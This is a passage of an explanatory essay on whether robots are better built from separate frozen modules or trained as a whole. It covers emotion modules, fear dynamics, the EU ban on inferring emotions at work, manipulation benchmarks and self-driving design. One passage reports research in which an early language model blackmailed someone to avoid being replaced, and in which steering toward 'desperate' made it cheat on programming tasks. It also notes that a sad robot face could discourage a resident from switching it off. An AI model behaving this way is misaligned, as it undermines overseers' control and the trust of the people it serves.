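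An earlier version of Kismet averaged all the tags before choosing an emotion, which has the same weakness as averaging two steering commands. When Kismet was tired, its low arousal cancelled the high arousal tag for the threatening toy, and the robot did not protect itself.

Kismet differs noticeably from the pure design because its designer wrote the detectors and tags by hand, and its emotions affected perception and behaviour as well as the face. It also had no legs, so a badly tuned fear response could do little harm.

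### A fixed source of discomfort

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a module that comes closer to a frozen one. His "intrinsic cost" module takes in a description of the current or predicted situation, s, and outputs one number for how uncomfortable it is:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + u_kIC_k(s)

Each term measures one kind of discomfort, such as a low battery, excessive force on a joint or dangerous heat. LeCun calls these "instinctive fears". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also counts violating hard-coded behavioural constraints as a discomfort. Other terms can reward the robot for standing up or for being near people. The module never learns, which LeCun insists on to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour.

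The terms are fixed, but another module, the configurator, adjusts their weights (the u values) to suit the task. Suppose a robot stands near a stove with a heat cost of 8 and a battery cost of 3. With both weights at 1, the total is 11, and heat contributes most of it. If the configurator lowers the weight on heat to 0.1, the total falls to 3.8 and the battery contributes more than heat, although the intrinsic cost module hasn't changed. To guarantee a lasting aversion to heat, a designer would have to fix a minimum for that weight too. The intrinsic cost module also depends on perception to describe the situation, so if the vision module misses the stove, the cost module produces no discomfort in response to it.

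LeCun's robot would use the cost to plan, by predicting the discomfort of several courses of action and choosing the one with the least. The manager program in the pure design cannot predict, so it could apply the same cost only to the present situation. It would move the robot away from the stove only after the robot had reached it.

### Recent systems

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use a fear-like signal to control movement. *APREBot (2025)* calculates a threat level from nearby obstacles and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, which sets the blend of a cautious navigation controller and a fast evasive reflex. Training also rewards the reflex for returning quickly to a stable posture once the threat subsides. The driving system in *Brain-SAD*, by Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), switches between policies instead of blending them, using its ordinary policy when the fear signal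 is mild and an emergency policy when it is strong. The team reports that it succeeds more often and recovers from collisions faster than existing methods. However, it calculates fear by simulating how the traffic will move over the next few steps, which a manager program cannot do.

Fear can also change the robot's map. In *Language as Cost (2025)*, a language model gives every hazard in view an anxiety score, which shapes the area the robot tries to avoid around that hazard. NEMO, a system described in the survey *Artificial Emotion (2025)*, is closer to a hand-written manager. It adds an "emotion selector" to a behaviour tree, and the selector reorders subtasks according to the robot's emotional state.

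The best match for a separate module that works on a frozen one comes from Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*. They first trained a controller to pursue three goals, namely achievement, energy and safety, with any mixture of priorities. They then froze it and trained a second network to choose the mixture, rewarding that network only for a high-level goal such as long survival. At each step the controller takes the action a with the highest value of

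w · Q(s, a, w)

where w is the list of priorities and Q is the controller's estimate of how much each action serves each goal. Suppose that recharging scores 8 for energy and 1 for achievement, while picking fruit scores 1 and 6. (The scores really vary a little with w, and this example leaves safety out.) With priorities of 0.7 and 0.3, recharging wins by 5.9 to 2.5. With 0.2 and 0.8, picking fruit wins by 5.0 to 2.4.

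The second network learned to put energy first and to switch to achievement when no more energy was available. It did better than the fixed priorities and hand-written rules the team tried. This is evidence that a learned emotion module can be worth having, though only from a small simulated grid. The controller had also learned from the start to accept priorities as an input, unlike an ordinary walking module. The team states that it does not claim the network has subjective feelings.

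### A fear level, second by second

Suppose an installer gives the care-home robot a fear level, F, which the emotion module updates once a second:

new F = r × old F + m

Here m is the amount of fast movement nearby, from 0 to 1, and r is the fraction of fear that remains after one second. Continuing the errand has a priority of 5. Retreating has a basic priority of 2, which fear multiplies:

priority of retreating = 2 × (1 + F)

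The robot therefore backs away whenever F is above 1.5. A visitor hurries past for three seconds, during which m is 1, and then the corridor is quiet.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F with fast decay (r = 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F with slow decay (r = 0.95) | 1.00 | 1.95 | 2.85 | 2.71 | 2.57 | 1.54 | 1.46 | 1.19 |

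The robot retreats for one second with fast decay and for 14 seconds with slow decay. A tester who tried the slow-decay robot with only one passer-by might call it cautious and approve it.

But at lunchtime somebody passes every 20 seconds. The robot with fast decay loses one second in every 20. The robot with slow decay resumes its errand for five seconds before the second visitor arrives, then doesn't resume it again until the corridor clears. Its fear level is still 1.62 when the third visitor arrives, and eventually swings between about 1.9 and 4.4. This robot doesn't get the water to room 4, even though every module is working as designed.

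Retreating can also raise the fear level. A robot that suddenly steps backwards makes people jump aside, and their movement counts towards m. If their reactions add an amount k every second while the robot retreats, F settles at

k / (1 − r)

If that value is above 1.5, the retreat sustains itself, and the robot keeps backing away until there are no people left nearby or it reaches the end of the corridor. With r at 0.5, k has to exceed 0.75, which means people scattering in all directions. If r is 0.95, k only has to exceed 0.075, and someone shifting in a chair might be enough for that.

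Faster decay helps, but it can make the robot forget too soon. If a door keeps swinging in the wind, the robot retreats for a second, returns, and retreats again. *The Irrational Machine (2025)* describes both faults in a simulated agent that looks for food among poisonous squares. Remembered risk made the agent keep taking a safer detour, which the paper calls a phobia. If the weight on risk jumps after a bad outcome and then fades, the agent can instead alternate between the short route and the safe one.

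A better fix for the care-home robot is to limit any retreat to a few seconds and ignore movement that starts just after the robot's own. If the fear level stays high, the robot should stop and page the nurse.

### Misread faces, false displays and exploitation

Recognition modules can fail even when their accuracy sounds good. Suppose the robot sees 200 faces a day, of which four belong to people in distress. If the module detects 90% of real distress and raises a false alarm for 5% of everyone else, it will page the nurse about 13 times a day, and about ten of those pages will be false. The nurse may soon stop hurrying. Missed distress is harder to notice than a false alarm. Parkinson's disease, for example, can reduce facial movement, so a resident who has it may be miserable without showing it.

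Displays go wrong when they contradict what the robot is about to do. If the mood level sets the voice and a separate rule controls the legs, the robot may sound cheerful while backing into someone. Breazeal avoided this by driving Kismet's face and behaviour from the same active emotion. She also gave the face a lower threshold, so it reacted first and gave a person time to put the toy down. A modular robot could copy this by slowing its speech and showing a warning light before it retreats, but only if the interface sends the fear level to the display as well as to the manager program.

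People also learn which behaviour gets the response they want. If the distress number moves a resident up the queue, residents who groan at the robot will get their water sooner than those who wait quietly. A teenager who discovers the fear level can make the robot leave the corridor by waving for three seconds. The robot can also influence people. Breazeal (1999) presented Kismet's ability to "socially influence its human caregiver into satisfying its goals" as a success, and the robot's sorrowful expression was there to attract attention. In a research robot this keeps a conversation going, but a manufacturer could use the same sad face to discourage a lonely resident from switching the robot off.

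The most dangerous failure is an emotion that overrides a safety rule. Suppose the installer gives "stop for anyone within a metre" a priority of 10, twice that of the errand. When fear peaks at 4.4 at lunchtime, retreating has a priority of 10.9, so the robot steps back when it should stand still, perhaps onto someone behind it. Fixed-priority arbitration prevents this if the stopping rules rank above every action whose priority the emotion module can multiply.

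An emotion can also weaken a safety rule by changing the judgement that triggers it. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) had a vision-language model assess photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model flagged only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the other 28 buildings. Zhou then identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with fear in unrelated pictures. Without changing the model's weights, Zhou added this pattern while the model assessed the buildings, and it flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings. When Zhou subtracted the pattern instead, the model flagged no buildings.

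Fear did not help the model to see damage better. Zhou separated the two effects with signal detection theory, in which H is the share of unsafe buildings flagged, F is now the share of other buildings flagged by mistake, and z converts a share into a distance on a bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two groups apart. It fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The second, c, measures how much evidence the model needs before it raises an alarm, and it fell from 1.35 to −0.16. These figures imply about ten false alarms among the 28 other buildings, up from none. That may be worthwhile after an earthquake, since a missed hazard can do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection. But a mood that drifted the other way would just as easily stop the model from raising alarms.

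### Whether emotion can be a separate part

Brain research gives some reason to doubt that emotion can be a separate component. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa has argued that brain regions do not divide neatly into emotional and cognitive ones. In one experiment that Zhou reviews, people chose between the same options described in different ways. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in detecting threats, tracked how strongly the wording swayed them. Anxiety also biases what people attend to and how they interpret ambiguous events. If emotion works by changing perception and judgement from within, a module that sends one number to a manager program leaves out most of what emotion does.

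Zhou's own experiment suggests the same thing. The system worked in two stages, perception then reasoning, and adding the fear pattern at the perception stage alone reproduced 94.4% of the effect. A fear module connected only to the manager program would have no access to that stage.

One reply is that parts can influence each other constantly and still be separate. Much of fear's effect on Zhou's model was to lower the amount of evidence it required, and a manager program can do that without access to the vision module's internals. When the fear level is high, the manager could slow the legs for any obstacle detected with a confidence above 0.3 instead of 0.7. This works only if the interface lets the vision module report low-confidence detections and the module does so.

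Psychologists also disagree about what emotion is. Agnes Moors's goal-directed theory, on which Liu, Tan and colleagues rely, treats emotional behaviour as ordinary goal pursuit with unusually important goals, and does not require a dedicated emotion module. Yet the same team used a separate network to set priorities, which worked because the frozen controller already had an input for them. This suggests that an emotion module can be separate to the extent that the other modules were built to receive its output. The human evidence is also mixed. Zhou cites a meta-analysis that links fear with less risk-taking, but also a recent large experiment in which emotions from an unrelated source did not significantly change people's willingness to take risks.

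Language models raise a different problem, because emotion-like states can appear in them without anyone designing an emotion module. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To find a pattern for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Adding the "blissful" pattern to the model's activations made it more likely to choose an activity, and adding the "hostile" pattern made it less likely to do so.

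In one test, an early version of the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and it did so 22% of the time. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this rate to 72%, while strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. The released model rarely behaves this way. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that "desperate" also made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed. A separate display module could not reliably reveal such a state.

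Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its activity. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, although the model can retrieve earlier ones. The care-home robot's mood level, by contrast, accumulates over days.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts? (2026)* objects that the patterns may represent situations instead of emotions. A story about a frightened person is usually also about danger, so a pattern extracted from such stories could stand for either. Zhou's controls only partly answer this objection. A random pattern and a happiness pattern had no significant effect on the building assessments, which shows that the fear pattern's effect was specific, but a pattern for "dangerous scene" might have worked as well.

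A robot that uses a language model to understand speech may contain internal states that change its behaviour, whether or not it also has an emotion module, and the practical risk for a builder is the same whatever those states are called. Using a small network does not avoid this risk, because *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* found patterns with similar effects in models with as few as 124 million weights. Finding such states inside a language model takes a research project, whereas an inspector can read the care-home robot's mood level as a single number.

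### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. The Act's preamble cites the weak scientific basis of such systems, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

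The ban affects only recognition modules. It doesn't cover a screen that displays a smile or a fear level that rises with nearby movement, because neither infers anyone's emotions. The Act also leaves out physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the detection of obvious expressions or gestures unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. A building may therefore detect that someone is running or has fallen.

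An automated office building would break the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work if its vision module estimated how employees felt and its lift module sent cars first to those who looked most frustrated, even if the aim was to help. The ban has exceptions for safety and medical use, but they are narrow under the European Commission's guidelines. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, and the medical exception does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. A system that detected panic to direct an evacuation would be more likely to qualify.

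A care home is a harder case because it is a workplace for the nurses and a home for the residents. The guidelines allow a shop to analyse its customers in some circumstances, if it does not also track its employees. By the same reasoning, the robot could estimate a resident's distress, but it also meets nurses, and its module computes a distress score for every face. Discarding the nurses' scores afterwards might not be enough, because the system would already have inferred their emotions. It would be safer to run the module only when a resident has called the robot and no staff are in view, or to replace it with a call button. The Act classes even permitted emotion recognition as high-risk and requires the operator to inform the people exposed to it.

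## Whether separate modules perform worse than a system trained as a whole

A separate emotion network can work if the controller below it already has an input for priorities. Vision, grasping and walking modules need much more information from each other, and an engineer has to guess in advance what that information will be. Joint training lets the modules learn what to pass on. Whether this makes a better robot is one of the main disputes in the field, and the evidence varies by task.

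One argument for training modules separately is that the data is easier to get. A vision module can learn from existing photographs and a walking module from falls in a simulator, so nobody has to record hundreds of hours of one particular robot fetching water. Engineers can also trace a failure to one part and replace it.

Supporters of joint training reply that the parts adapt to each other's errors, and that the system avoids hand-designed messages, which can omit details that turn out to matter. But joint training requires examples of the whole task, and failures are hard to trace to a particular part of the network.

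### TiPToP against a single network

Shen and colleagues made an unusually detailed comparison, using a robot arm at a table. In one task, the arm had to "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray" from a table of similar snacks. TiPToP handles such a task as follows:

1. A camera on the arm's wrist takes one pair of images from slightly different positions.
2. A frozen network compares the two images and estimates the distance to every visible point. Another network uses these points to propose grips.
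3. Meanwhile, Google's vision-language model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 names the objects, draws a box around each one and turns the instruction into a formal goal, with one packet on each tray. A further network traces the objects' outlines.
4. Ordinary code wraps each object's points in a convex hull, which is the tightest shape without dents, and matches each grip to the nearest object.
5. A planning program lists possible sequences of actions. It tries many combinations of grips, arm positions and resting places for each sequence, and adjusts them until nothing collides.
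6. A motion planner computes the path, and the arm follows it to within about 5 mm without taking another picture.

The rival system was π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations with this type of arm. π0.5-DROID keeps taking in new images as the arm moves. TiPToP used no robot demonstrations, but its networks were trained on other large datasets, so it doesn't need recordings of the whole task but doesn't necessarily use less data overall.

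| Kind of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: move one object | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Other objects in the way or nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instruction needs interpreting, such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All tasks | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

TiPToP did worse than π0.5-DROID only on the simplest tasks, and only because of one scene. It failed all ten attempts to put a banana in a bin, usually after carrying the banana to the bin, while π0.5-DROID succeeded nine times. Shen and colleagues blame the convex hull, which fills in the banana's curve and so gives the planner a shape fatter than the banana. On the other four simple scenes, TiPToP succeeded 22 times out of 30 and π0.5-DROID 18 times. The camera images showed the curve, but a hand-designed step discarded it, a kind of loss that joint training can avoid.

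The single network also did better when a grip slipped, because it could try again. It put the red cubes on a plate in all five attempts, while TiPToP succeeded once.

In the 75 trials run by an outside team, TiPToP won by 42 successes to 27. It won by 28 to 19 out of 50 in simulation, and by a wider margin, 28 to 9 out of 40, on the developers' own robot. The tasks differed between the three settings, so the wider margin may not mean that the developers favoured their own system, but the outside team's result is the safer guide.

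Shen and colleagues also tested TiPToP on nine simulated household tasks from MolmoSpaces, running 1,000 episodes of each. It succeeded in 46.1% of episodes. The best other system not trained on the benchmark's kind of data scored 41.3%, and π0.5-DROID scored 13.6%. MolmoBot, a vision-language-action model that was trained on such data, scored 60.1%. TiPToP had the advantage of exact distances from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate, but it used only one camera while other entrants used several. The results suggest that a single network can clearly outperform a modular system when its training matches the task, but can do much worse when it doesn't.

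### What the modules revealed about 55 failures

In a separate set of 173 trials, the developers traced each of the 55 failures to a part of the system. Grasping caused 31 of them, wrong object shapes 13, and recognition errors 6. In the other 5, the planner found no workable plan in time.

Knowing which step failed shows the team where to work next. TiPToP succeeded in 118 of the 173 trials, or 68%. Without the 31 grasping failures, the rate would have been 86%, provided nothing else went wrong in those trials. A team with a single network could count the 55 failures and watch the videos, but would have no intermediate outputs to inspect.

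The numbers make the categories look more clear-cut than they are. Many of the grasping failures could have been recovered with a second attempt, so taking only one picture contributed to them as much as the network that proposed the grip did. A better grasping module would reduce these failures, but so would a few lines of code that checked the gripper and tried again.

The team also adapted TiPToP to another make of robot arm in two to three hours and added a skill for wiping whiteboards in under a day.

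TiPToP is strong evidence for frozen, separately trained networks, but not for a simple manager program, because its planner is far more capable than that. Its lead over π0.5-DROID came from tasks with clutter, ambiguous instructions or several steps, where the planner and Gemini contribute most. On simple tasks, where a fixed list of steps would be enough, the two systems performed about equally well. OK-Robot, with its fixed chain of steps, is closer to a design with frozen modules and a simple manager, but it was tested on different tasks, so its results are little help in judging how it would compare with π0.5-DROID.

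### Better parts in a worse whole

Some tasks are difficult for both modular systems and single networks. *GeoMind* (2026) tested both on robot tasks that require spatial understanding, with the same time limits and success criteria, and both had low success rates. The modular agents used a vision-language model to choose a target and a script to move the arm there. Separating these steps doesn't help much if the model chooses the wrong target.

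Choosing the best available model for each module doesn't guarantee the best robot. *PLanAR* (2026) used Gemini Flash to interpret the task and plan grips, Qwen3-VL-Plus to detect objects and Claude Opus to check the result, because each model had scored competitively on its job. The combination did not consistently beat Gemini Flash doing every job, and its benefit depended on the task and the room.

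How a robot turns decisions into movement can matter more than which model makes the decisions. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) found that a vision-language model succeeded 76.2% of the time in a simulated test when it could move objects directly, without using the robot's arm. When it had to use the arm, it succeeded 22.5% of the time with an existing set-up called RoboProbe and 59.2% with Auriga, which has the model describe a complete sequence of actions in each call instead of a single step. The RoboProbe score therefore greatly understated the quality of the model's decisions. The researchers could measure this because they could remove the arm from the system and keep the model's decision-making in place.

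### When walking and grasping affect each other

Dividing the work among separate modules is harder for a humanoid robot than for an arm bolted to a table, because a humanoid has to keep its balance and its arms and legs constantly affect each other. Figure bases its case for Helix 02, which it introduced in January 2026, on this difficulty. It argues that hand-overs between separate walking and grasping controllers are slow and brittle.

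A small calculation shows how much lifting an object affects the robot's balance. If a robot of mass M holds an object of mass m at a horizontal distance d in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by

m × d / (M + m)

Suppose the robot weighs 38 kg and holds an object 40 cm in front of its centre of mass. A 300-gram cup moves the combined centre of mass forward by 3 mm, which would probably not affect a walking module. A 10 kg laundry basket moves it by 8.3 cm. If the robot's toes reach 12 cm beyond its original centre of mass, the basket uses up more than two thirds of the margin before the robot tips forward.

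In Figure's main demonstration, Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a continuous run of 61 actions over four minutes. It closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot while its hands were full. A set of modules could close the drawer this way only if an engineer had thought of using the hip.

Helix 02, which Figure calls a single neural system, has three layers. The top layer interprets the scene and the instruction, then sends the middle layer a list of numbers whose meaning the system learned in training. The middle layer turns these numbers and the sensor readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. The bottom layer follows those targets and keeps the robot balanced, 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this bottom layer entirely in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement. Helix 02 therefore still has parts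 with different jobs, divided by speed instead of by limb.

The demonstration shows that the approach can work, but not how often. The Decoder points out that Figure gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts the video took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would cope in a different kitchen.

Academic studies have more mixed results. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot whose arm policy had learned to place the hand relative to the torso. When the robot walked, the torso's movement also moved the hand, which is a problem when pushing a cart at a constant height. The researchers added a third policy that adjusts the arm's target, and the hand then stayed at around 0.9 metres. This is the same kind of fix as the learned correction on the ATLAS humanoid, and it keeps the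 modules separate.

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ULC*, trained a single policy for the legs, torso and arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid. They report that it followed commands more accurately and could reach a larger area than systems with separate controllers. The policy still had to learn in stages, first to walk, then to change its height, and then to move its torso and arms. Each stage began only after scores on the earlier skills passed set thresholds, because otherwise the new skill could erase the old ones. *PILOT* (2026) describes a similar difficulty, in which different goals push a single policy's weights in conflicting directions. Separate controllers avoid that conflict during training but may send the body conflicting commands later.

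Sun and colleagues also attached random weights to the simulated robot's wrists during training, so that it learned to balance with a load. A team could do the same for a separate walking module. The module could then keep the robot balanced while it carried the laundry basket, without having trained with the arm policy, provided the training loads were heavy enough.

*BAT* (Baek, Kim and Ha, 2026) compared two controllers on 5,171 recorded human motions. The one with separate arm and leg policies generally moved the upper body more accurately. The one that controlled the whole body together controlled the legs better and was more stable when running. The two controllers came from different projects, so the division between arms and legs may not explain all of these differences.

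The team then froze both controllers and trained a program to switch between them. The combined system succeeded on 85.2% of long sequences of familiar motions and 71.3% of those with unfamiliar ones. This is close to the pure design of frozen modules and a simple manager, except that the selector consists of two trained networks and a rule for choosing between their answers. A hand-written manager could switch more simply, for example by using the whole-body controller for running and the divided one for pouring water, but someone would have to specify which controller handles each motion.

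Results like these also depend on what else is in the robot. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared policies for humanoids using five whole-body controllers and found that the ranking of the policies could change with the controller.

### The argument from the number of examples

The best-known theoretical argument for separate parts comes from research on self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that a system trained as a whole can need exponentially more training examples than one made of meaningful parts. Both work for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

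They first consider testing a car that must fail no more than once in a million situations. A car that fails twice in a million will, on average, go through 500,000 situations before its first failure, so a tester with far fewer examples cannot tell it from a car that meets the requirement. In general, checking for a failure rate of ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε. Training the car is likely to take many more.

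Now suppose an accident requires several things to go wrong together. A car might hit another only if its camera system misses it, its radar system misses it, and it is in a dangerous position. If z₁ to z_T are these events, then

P(accident) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

The number c limits how strongly the events depend on each other, and is 1 if they are independent. If there are three events, each with a chance of one in a million, and c is 1.1, the chance of an accident is at most about 1.3 in a billion billion. Confirming such a rate by testing the whole car would take about a billion billion examples. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would support the one-in-a-million figures with 95% confidence. Each additional safeguard of this quality makes the whole-car test about a million times longer but hardly changes the test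 of the parts.

The weak point is c. Suppose the camera and the radar system never miss a car in clear weather but each miss one in a thousand in heavy fog, and one situation in a thousand is foggy. Each then misses one car in a million overall. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same car once in a trillion situations. They actually do so once in a billion, because fog affects both at the same time, so c would have to be about 1,000, not 1.1. Measuring c directly requires observing both systems fail together, and the method was supposed to avoid the need to observe such rare events.

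The multiplication also applies only to safeguards that back each other up. In a chain of steps, such as fetching a cup, the chances of failure add up instead. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore add the failure rates of the subsystems. They also add a term for accidents that happen even though every subsystem works, such as a burst tyre, and assume it is close to zero. That term can be large when the manager program is poor, as in the peg experiment.

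A further reply is that the advantage comes from being able to test the parts, which does not require training them separately. If a jointly trained car also outputs a list of the vehicles it has detected, engineers can count its misses in the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that joint training also has a data advantage, because nobody has to label the correct output of every part.

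In more recent theory, the penalty is smaller for a related problem, where a model reaches an answer by applying a learned step T times. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the training examples show every intermediate step, the number of examples needed does not grow with T, under a standard limit on how complex the step can be. If the examples show only the final answer, the number grows at most in proportion to T, not exponentially.

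Computing time can be a larger obstacle. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that, for some simple models, learning from final answers alone is computationally hard even when learning a single step is easy. Sometimes, though, the whole task is easier to learn than a single step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the single step takes many examples to learn but the final answer takes none, because it is always the same. Similarly, a cleaning robot that puts all rubbish in one bin doesn't need to learn to tell a crisp packet from a sweet wrapper.

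Ten years after the original paper, its authors returned to the subject with a different argument. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, consider a network that learns from drivers' choices. In ordinary traffic, several choices are often acceptable but each recording shows only one, so these examples push the network's weights about at random. A rare situation pushes them in a consistent direction, but seldom. After T training steps, the ratio of useful signal to noise for a situation with probability p is roughly

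p × √(T × d)

where d is the number of values in the input. To keep the ratio the same, a situation that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps. The calculation uses a very simple network, and its authors say that it does not rule out end-to-end learning. In a companion article, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they recommend finding the rare situations and training on many variations of them, which is what a tool developed by Mobileye does. They also say that additional training on intermediate tasks, such as tracking objects, makes the signal stronger. A jointly trained system can use both remedies.

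### Where self-driving companies stand in 2026

The car industry has moved away from large collections of small modules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes early systems with one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green. Waymo says that this "modular spaghetti becomes unmaintainable at scale" and now uses fewer, larger models. This is a serious warning for anyone who plans to keep adding modules to a robot, although a care-home robot with three or four is far from that scale.

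Waymo still divides its driving system into parts rather than using one undivided network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one part that combines the sensor readings quickly, another that interprets unusual scenes more slowly, and a third that predicts what others will do and plans the car's path. The parts exchange learned lists of numbers, and training adjusts all of them together. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." The system also outputs recognisable objects and road features, which engineers and a separate checking system can use.

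Tesla and Wayve put more emphasis on a single network. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company's earlier modular software was easier to debug, but that human values were very hard to write as code. How long to wait for a hesitant pedestrian, for example, is easy to demonstrate but difficult to state as a rule. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, reports that Mercedes-Benz agreed in September to use Wayve's system in production cars within two years.

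Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios notes that stricter standards would also favour Waymo, which has more driverless experience than its rivals. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but this does not compare its cars with another design. Even a direct comparison of crash rates with Tesla would not settle which way of training is better, because Waymo's cars also use laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras.

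Both sides' marketing may exaggerate the difference between their systems, according to Understanding AI, which points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Other companies openly combine the approaches. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes dedicated models for sensing, planning and acting alongside end-to-end learning. Nvidia runs a conventional driving system next to a learned one, and an arbitration layer evaluates the two proposed paths and picks one, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). This layer does a similar job to the manager program, but it chooses between two complete driving systems instead of between separate modules for seeing and steering.

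None of these companies describes the pure design. Their systems show that separate training and freezing are different decisions, since engineers can train several parts together and then fix all the weights before release. A robot built that way would keep the benefits of numbered, unchanging versions, but engineers would lose the ability, already limited in the modular robot, to replace one part without testing its effect on the others.

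### Coupling, data and the value of a traceable fault

Separate modules work best when their jobs barely affect each other. They suit a building well, because its lifts and cleaning machines have separate bodies and mostly just need to coordinate their use of corridors. They also suit the care-home robot reasonably well while it carries cups on a tray. If it starts lifting laundry or helping residents out of chairs, the case for training the arms and legs together becomes much stronger. A builder can check whether joint training is needed by measuring how much worse the walking module performs while the arms do their heaviest work.

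The amount of data matters as well, and one care home could not easily record 350 hours of good demonstrations. A manufacturer with 10,000 robots in use could record 350 hours of operation in about two minutes, although these would be the robots' own attempts, including their mistakes. Even a large fleet will have few recordings of the rarest accidents. Parts of the same machine can also need different amounts of data. In TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shashua said that driving decisions need far more examples than perception, and Mobileye produces many of them in simulation.

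Being able to trace a fault matters most where failures are serious and someone can fix the part responsible. The owner of a soft-toy warehouse may prefer a robot that drops fewer toys, even if nobody can explain the remaining drops. But if a robot knocks over a care home resident, the home has to decide whether its other robots can keep working. A record showing that the vision module had classified the corridor as empty would help with that decision in a way that a higher average success rate would not.

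A manufacturer could train only part of a robot jointly. It could start with separate modules and use its fault records to find the two that most often fail together. It could then train those two jointly, freeze the result and test it as a single module.

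## How safe parts can make an unsafe machine

A machine can be unsafe even when every module in it has passed its tests, whether engineers trained the modules separately or jointly. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in computer-controlled systems, describes accidents in which every part did what its specification required. Checking each module against its specification therefore cannot rule out such accidents.

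Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told to make it leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm after any fault in the plant. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after it had added catalyst to the reactor and begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the air. No part had failed, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

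NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander when its software took sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had landed. According to Leveson, the parts worked as designed, but the designers had misunderstood their combined effect.

Leveson therefore separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part will meet its specification for a given time under given conditions, and a laboratory can measure it on a single valve. Whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Reliability still matters a great deal. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. But the number of mistakes is a poor measure of danger, since most may only spill water, while a correct movement in the wrong place can injure someone.

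### Correct behaviour in the wrong place

The care-home robot could have an accident of this kind. Suppose it reaches room 4 with the water just as the resident, who uses a walking frame, is coming out to find the toilet. The vision module correctly reports a person 90 cm away, and the manager program stops the legs in the doorway. The resident cannot get past and becomes upset. The emotion module correctly reports a distress level of 0.85, so the manager program plays its reassuring sentence, pages the nurse and keeps the legs still. The robot is now causing the distress that keeps it there. Eventually the resident lets go of the frame, tries to squeeze past and falls.

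To prevent this, the design needs a rule for the whole robot, such as never waiting in the only way out of a room. Retraining a module would not prevent it. The manager program could follow the rule by backing the robot out of doorways before it waits, but only if the installer has marked the doorways on the map and some sensor covers the space behind the robot.

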